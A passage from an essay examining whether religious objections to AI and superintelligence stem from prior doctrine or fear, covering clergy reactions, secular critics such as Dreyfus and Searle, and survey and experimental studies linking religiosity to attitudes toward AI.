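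These believers were calmer than the people building AI. Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science said he was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their finances began to look shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought human extinction "seems overblown", though he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both compared AI to the Tower of Babel.

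If these Christians objected because bad news had frightened them, we would expect them to be at least as alarmed as Amodei. Merrifield's suspicion may be fair, but it affects only how far we should trust the companies. He himself points out that people outside the companies, who have no shares to sell, had been asking for caution for years.

David Watts, a biophysicist, sounds more like someone with a prior commitment. He calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". But someone who believes in souls could also expect machines to outperform us, as long as performance doesn't require a soul. Watts adds that superintelligence could replace us only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas humanity survived for millennia without it. This isn't very reassuring, because there are now more than eight billion of us, and most of us depend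 on electric pumps and refrigerators to stay alive. The biological weapons that Amodei worries about would also work without robots once somebody had released them.

*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson started from the Book of Revelation, told the congregation that "AI wants to be God", and explained how AI would fit into the end times. He said his congregation's questions had prompted the sermon, and that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

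Here fear clearly came first, at least among the congregation, but it doesn't explain the content of the sermon. Hutchinson could have offered comfort or advice about jobs, but he turned to Revelation because he already believed that it describes how the world will end. American preachers have found signs of the end in the Soviet Union and in supermarket barcodes, and a prophecy that fits whatever people are worried about isn't evidence that any of those worries are justified. Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people predict doom, the more others say that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". They shouldn't conclude this, because he would presumably have preached from Revelation whether or not AI was dangerous.

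Other reactions from that September followed the same pattern. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, a blogger on the religion site Patheos (religionprof, 2026) responded to talk of rogue AI by saying that his big concern was that people would treat the work of their hands as divine, which is Isaiah's complaint. Klett, in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*, reports that Lennox also feared a generation losing touch with Scripture. These people seem to have spoken because of the news, or because a journalist called them about it, but to have drawn much of what they said from their existing beliefs. The news can't have created the objections, since the first Southern Baptist statement came out in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and Moore's letter more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

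Circumstances may affect how strongly people object. In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, DeLashmutt (2026) thinks that fears about AI in Europe and North America are justified, but that institutions with fewer inherited resources show that resistance "can also be a luxury". A seminary with neither a good library nor a full staff may feel less able to turn down an AI tutor than one with both. But this difference is about whether to use the technology. Samuel, in India, denies that a computer is conscious as firmly as anyone in Rome, and there is no sign that being poorer makes anyone more willing to think it is.

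### Critics without a religion

Several well-known critics of AI reached conclusions like the Vatican's without relying on theology. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Penrose says he doesn't believe in any established religion. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't depend on God or the soul. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

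| | What a computer lacks | Could some other machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | A body, and the know-how that comes from living among people | Perhaps, if it had a body and a life much like ours |
| Penrose | A physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate | Perhaps, if engineers could build something that used the same physics |
| Searle | The brain's power to cause understanding | Yes, if it had the same causal powers |
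| Bender and Koller | Any link between words and the world | Yes, if it learned from more than text |
| Thomists | An immaterial intellect | No |

Only the objection in the last row rules out every machine. The secular critics support the claim that a computer doesn't understand what it says, but give almost no support to the claim that nothing we build ever could. Many other secular thinkers disagree with them even on the first claim. The critics' support is also less independent of believers than it looks, since Penrose developed his main argument from that of Lucas, an Anglican.

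Secular critics have been embarrassed too. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to one. He said he had only been describing the programs of the day, and Marks might say something similar now.

The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous has much better support. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the same Statement as Benanti. Hinton thinks chatbots really understand what they say, and Benanti thinks no machine has wisdom or a soul. Both want to stop superintelligence until someone can show it is safe, but a shared view about the nature of machines can't be what persuades them, because they disagree about nearly everything the theology is about.

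Benanti says that AI systems must always be legal "objects, never subjects", because rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. But newborn babies have rights, and they are capable of neither. He could give the usual Catholic reply that a baby has a rational nature, but he would then need to show that no machine could have one, which would bring the argument back to Aquinas.

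Zahidul Islam cites two secular philosophers whose arguments support him less than they may seem to. Deborah Johnson argues that computers lack real intentions, and Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent must be conscious. Both are discussing who can be blamed, which doesn't settle who can be wronged. It is wrong to torture a dog, for example, even though a dog has no duties. Himma's condition also leaves open whether a machine that turned out to be conscious could be a moral agent.

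At least one of the people building AI wants the question of its consciousness left open. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes a *New York Times* report that Pope Leo's position against AI consciousness had alarmed Olah so much that he proposed withdrawing from the event. He and his colleagues privately lobbied Leo's advisers to take the possibility seriously. Olah knows a great deal about how the models work, but nobody has a test for consciousness, so neither his expertise nor Leo's office settles the question.

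Some conclusions have no support outside the doctrines they come from. These include the claims that no machine could ever receive a soul, that making a superior mind would offend God, and that AI will play a part in the events of Revelation. This doesn't make them false. If God has revealed things people could not have discovered, we should expect unbelievers not to know them. But a preacher who defends them this way can't also cite Hinton's fears as confirmation, because Hinton is afraid of something else.

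## What surveys and experiments show

Most of the believers quoted so far write, teach or preach for a living. Few other religious people have published anything about superintelligence, but psychologists have begun to ask them about AI. In some studies, more religious people are more anxious about AI, while in others they trust it more and ask it for moral advice more often.

### Anxiety in Chile and the United States

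*God or the Machine?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether religious attitudes to AI rest on commitments or fears. One of its two surveys compared religiosity with anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The other asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI, and measured their religiosity in more detail. In both countries, more religious people tended to view AI more negatively.

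The American survey left out people with no religion, so it compares more devout people with less devout ones, not with atheists. A link like this can also be real but weak. Researchers usually express its strength as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. With 1,021 people, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough to be statistically significant, but you could infer almost nothing about any particular Chilean from one that small. It is more impressive that the link appeared in two such different countries.

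The American survey also tested three possible explanations of the link:

- moral progressivism, which is roughly a willingness to revise traditional moral rules;
- the belief that God created human beings in his image;
- aversion to playing God.

Psychologists call such explanations mediators because each is a possible step between a cause and its effect. Suppose people who go to church more often dislike AI more. Perhaps churchgoing strengthens their belief that humans are made in God's image, and the belief makes them dislike AI. To test this, a researcher estimates how much the belief increases with churchgoing, and how much the dislike increases with the belief among people who go to church equally often. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the link that the belief explains. The rest is the direct effect.

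*God or the Machine?* concludes that the link may depend on factors such as "social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature". These attitudes are presumably the aversion to playing God. "Social identity" is less clear, but it may mean moral progressivism, since people's views on changing moral rules reveal a lot about which side they identify with. The conclusion does not separately mention belief in the image of God, which theologians have written most about, although "such as" leaves room for it.

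Aversion to playing God has the clearest support, but it could be a commitment or a fear, since some people object on principle and others because they expect harm. In 2019 the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that people saw a new scientific procedure as less acceptable than an established one, and as involving more playing God. God's rights presumably don't depend on how familiar a procedure is. If the aversion wears off with familiarity, some of it is probably unease about new things, expressed in religious language.

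Mediation analysis also can't show which step came first. The researchers assume that religiosity comes first and leads to feeling threatened. But the same pattern would appear if AI frightened people and they then explained their fear as an objection to playing God, which is close to what Turing suspected of his opponents. To tell the difference, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after an alarming event, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If their belief that humans are made in the image of God grew stronger afterwards, fear would be contributing to the commitment.

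Another problem is that moral progressivism may be a common cause rather than a step in the chain. It could lead some people both to drift away from church and to welcome AI, and then religion and dislike of AI would go together without either causing the other. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* proposes that conservatives see more risk in general, and so see more risk in AI when the stakes are high. Religious Americans are more conservative than other Americans on average, so some of the apparent effect of their religion may be the effect of their politics.

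Anxiety about AI is not limited to believers. Church Times reported a 2025 survey in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. A devout American who worries about AI is therefore in the majority, and a religious explanation has to account only for believers' extra worry.

### Asking a chatbot what is right

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed two samples of Americans in 2025, 695 people in all, balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. People who prayed and attended services more often also reported asking AI chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 in one sample and 0.33 in the other. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and political views.

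A correlation of 0.31 means that religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people consult a chatbot. This relationship is modest, but it is in the opposite direction to the Chilean result.

The researchers then looked for mediators, and the table shows their figures for the first sample. The scales have different lengths, so only the last column allows a fair comparison.

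| Possible step | Increase per point of religious behaviour | Increase in AI advice per point of the step | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking many other sources for moral advice | 0.256 | 0.882 | 0.226 |
| Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities | 0.215 | 0.310 | 0.067 |
| Open-mindedness about moral questions | 1.141 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The whole link comes to about 0.32, of which religion's direct effect is only 0.026. About seven tenths of the link runs through the habit of asking other sources, which was measured without counting AI, clergy or scripture. Another fifth runs through seeing chatbots as authorities. The same two steps mattered in the second sample, but they left nearly a third of the link unexplained.

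These figures suggest that religious people are more open to asking chatbots for moral advice because they seek it from more sources in general, not because they are especially drawn to machines. Doctrine seems to play little part. Religious participants were more inclined to think that morality is objective, which might make them care less whether the truth comes from a priest or a program. But that belief explained almost none of the link between religiosity and openness to chatbots in either sample. The habit of seeking advice, which did explain the link, is neither a commitment about minds nor a fear.

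The answer scale may explain part of the result. The questions about prayer, services, advice from others and advice from AI all had the same seven answers, from "never" to "once a day or more". Some people choose higher answers than others whatever the question, and this alone would make the four correlate. When the researchers instead asked people how religious they considered themselves, on a different scale, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27 but didn't disappear, so the shared scale can't explain the whole result.

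These findings are relevant to the charge of idolatry, the Vatican's fear that people will put AI in God's place. Zheng and colleagues think that religious people consult chatbots in addition to their usual sources, not instead of them. In the second sample, the link between religious behaviour and AI advice was stronger among people with easy access to plenty of other advice. This gives their view some support, but the pattern did not appear when they measured religiosity or interest in AI advice in other ways.

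The Vatican could more reasonably worry about people who regard a chatbot as a trusted moral authority. Religious people were somewhat more likely to see one this way, but in the second sample the difference was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for age, education, politics and other factors. Asking for advice also doesn't mean following it, and the researchers didn't ask what people did next.

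In the survey of Americans that Church Times reported, 73 per cent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66 per cent said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Somebody could hold both views and still ask a chatbot for moral advice, such as whether to report a dishonest employer.

European research also finds believers who are at ease with AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* reports that, among students in Poland and the United Kingdom, those who practise their religion more often are more willing to trust AI. Fel and Kozak (2025), of the Catholic University of Lublin, found that the Christians they studied had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and most intense feelings. If religious objections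 came mainly from fear, we would expect the Christians to be more agitated than the non-believers.

### Thinking about God

Unlike a survey, an experiment might show that religion causes people to trust AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments with 2,462 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then measured how willing everyone was to take a recommendation from an AI instead of a human. The choices included films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Participants who had thought about God were more open to the AI's suggestions.

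Karataş and Cutright found that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes, so they relied less on human advisers. On this account, religion makes people more open to AI by humbling them, which is nearly the reverse of Turing's remark about our wish to feel superior.

Thinking about God may not increase acceptance of AI. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that had been run online, closely following the original procedures. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The entry reports effects between 0.00 and 0.03, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

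In their *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright suggested that the difference might be due to how faithfully participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both could matter, but random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, and a researcher who then counts only the people who followed instructions loses that advantage. People who spend several minutes thinking about God as instructed may be more devout than the rest, or just more cooperative. Testing the explanation requires a new experiment in which the researchers specify in advance which participants they will count.

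Moore and colleagues acknowledge that three of the original experiments have not been repeated. The original paper also used data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, which were consistent with its claim that religion is associated with using automated financial advisers. But those data are also correlational, so they can't replace the experiments.

Two smaller studies support only the first step of the explanation. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, Japanese participants, including Christians and followers of Shinto, wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God consistently made them feel smaller. This does not establish that feeling smaller makes people more willing to take a computer's advice about a dentist, since they might as easily turn to a priest for advice.

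### Does automation weaken religion?

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) presents five studies suggesting that AI draws people away from religion, which would give religious people a reason of their own to be wary of it.

In surveys across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, over two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3 per cent in a decade in countries with many industrial robots, but hardly changed in countries with few. Differences in wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity did not explain this. The researchers also found that religion declined faster in American metropolitan areas where the number of robots had grown faster, based on data from 110 areas.

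Seeing robots at work seems unlikely to have made many people lose their faith. Places that install robots differ from places that don't in many ways, and no analysis can adjust for all of them. So the researchers also studied individuals, using a New Zealand survey that had followed people for 11 years, with 69,021 taking part at least once. They used the importance of programming in a person's job as a proxy for exposure to AI. People whose jobs were well above average on this measure had 45 per cent lower odds of believing in God.

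Most of that gap probably reflects who becomes a programmer. A stricter analysis of 5,542 people who answered at least six times separated differences between people from changes within the same person. The odds of belief were about 7 per cent lower for people in jobs with more programming, and about 2 per cent lower when someone moved into such a job. A 2 per cent change is small, though it could add up over a population. Few programmers in 2009 worked on anything we would now call AI, so the result may be about computing in general.

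In the fourth study, 238 workers at an Indonesian food factory, most of them Muslim, answered questions while the company was introducing AI. Those who used AI more in one week reported less religious thought and activity the next, even after the researchers controlled for how devout they were at the start. The study lasted three weeks, which is too short to tell whether workers were losing their faith or were just busy for a couple of weeks.

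The fifth was an experiment with 1,371 people, 977 in a preregistered main study and 394 in a pilot. Half read short passages about AI (ChatGPT, artificial X-ray images, and farm equipment that shares data and adjusts itself). The others read about scientific findings on sign language in the brain, vitamin D and skin cancer, and how plants exchange gases with the air. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group scored 0.43 points lower, or 0.71 points lower after adjusting for how impressive and technologically sophisticated the advances seemed. The adjusted gap was 1.05 points among religious participants and 0.19 among the others.

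Jackson and colleagues say that learning about AI decreased religious conviction, but their questions don't quite show that. A participant could disagree that a passage about ChatGPT brought her closer to God without feeling that it took her further away. Nobody measured participants' conviction beforehand, and there was no group that read nothing. The result may come from the science passages instead, because believers are more likely to see God's work in a leaf than in an advertisement for a chatbot.

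The researchers' explanation is that people think of AI as less bound by the laws of nature than ordinary science, and so as more like a god. Their evidence is that participants were less likely to call the AI advances examples of discovering or applying laws of nature. But participants could have answered this way just because a chatbot is a product and photosynthesis is a natural process, without any thought of miracles. The researchers admit that being associated with laws of nature isn't the same as being constrained by them.

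A simpler part of their theory is more plausible. People often pray for practical help, with an illness or a harvest, and they have fewer occasions to pray if a machine provides that help. A farmer who stops praying for rain because software runs his sprinklers may think about God less, but he hasn't started worshipping the software. His behavior differs from the idolatry that the Vatican describes and doesn't quite match anyone's in the prophets' stories.

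### Is this a good reason to worry?

These studies give some support to Lennox's fear that a generation will lose touch with Scripture. Believers also seem to anticipate this danger. In a further study by Jackson and colleagues, religious people who imagined taking a job in AI or in medicine expected the AI job to make them less religious. In other surveys, worldwide and in the United States, religious people viewed automation less favourably than others did, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to science. If automation does weaken religion, their suspicion is a response to a real risk.

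The prediction of decline is well founded, but only someone with a prior commitment to religion would fear it. A bishop who believes that people need God will think the decline a disaster, while a campaigning atheist might welcome it.

Evidence that programmers lose their faith a little faster also has little to do with most objections to superintelligence, because it doesn't show that machines can't reason or that they will escape control. If anything, it gives clergy a motive to belittle AI, since those who are losing members would like to hear that a rival to religion is a fraud.

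### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Who answered | What they answered about | Attitude of religious people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *God or the Machine?* | Chileans; religious Americans | Anxiety about AI; AI as a threat | More negative the more religious they were |
| Jackson and colleagues | People worldwide; Americans | How favourably they saw automation | Less favourable than others |
| Zheng and colleagues | Americans | How often they asked chatbots for moral advice | Asked more often |
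| *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* | Students in Poland and the UK | Trust in AI | More trusting |
| Fel and Kozak | Christians, other believers and non-believers | Emotions about AI | Christians moderate and slightly positive |

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because people can use AI and still worry about it. A woman could ask a chatbot one day whether to forgive her brother and tell a pollster the next that AI is a threat to society, and her behavior would support the findings of both *God or the Machine?* and Zheng.

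Countries also differ in how common religious students are. They are fairly ordinary in Poland but a minority in Britain, and being in a minority may affect how far someone trusts new things that the majority likes. Even two samples from one country can differ. The American survey in *God or the Machine?* included only religious people, while more than a quarter of Zheng's participants were atheists or agnostics.

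*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* measured how religious people were with a single question that had four answers, from "not religious" to "very religious". A Thomist bishop, a Southern Baptist and a Nepali who expects Kalki to be an artificial being could all choose "very religious". A survey that groups them together averages their different views, and may find little effect even though each holds a strong opinion. This could also be why habits such as prayer predict more than beliefs do in Zheng's results.

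The largest gap is that none of the surveys in the table covered a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Researchers asked instead about chatbots, care robots, financial software and AI in general. Attitudes to AI with minor effects may not carry over to AI with major ones. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* hypothesizes that politics makes no difference to how people feel about AI when little depends on it, but matters much more when a lot does. If religion works the same way, believers could be comfortable with an AI that recommends films and still be more likely than other people to object to one that runs the country.

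People also don't always describe themselves accurately. Zheng's team point out that a devout person may be embarrassed to admit asking a chatbot for moral advice, so the true link could be stronger than they found. Churchgoers are known to overstate their attendance, which would make every correlation in this literature less reliable.

### From believers to theologians

No survey can refute an argument such as Ross's, which most of the Chilean participants have presumably never heard of. But researchers can use surveys to investigate why an argument is popular, and Turing also made a claim about why people deny that machines can think. The studies of anxiety and advice don't test that claim, because they measure how people feel about AI.

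Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion* describes how Jackson and others gave 274 American Christians a sermon to read online. They told half of them that a human preacher had written it, and the other half that a highly advanced AI program had. The second group found the sermon less credible, because they thought an AI was less able to think or feel like a human being. So ordinary Christians do make something like the Vatican's claim about what machines are, and it affects how they respond to a sermon. It is unclear whether they got the idea from church. All the participants were Christians, and atheists might have said the same about a machine that preached, since it is reasonable to want a preacher who believes the sermon.

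To test Turing's suspicion, a researcher could ask religious and non-religious people whether a pocket calculator really adds, whether a chatbot understands what it writes, and whether a superintelligence would. Before the last question, half would read that experts had found a way to keep a superintelligence safe and under control, and half that nobody had. Safety has no bearing on whether a machine understands, so if the reassured group were more likely to say that a superintelligence would understand, fear would be behind some of the denials. If this happened only among believers, Turing would have been right about them in particular. Someone who answered no to all three questions, whichever version they read, would be acting on a commitment.
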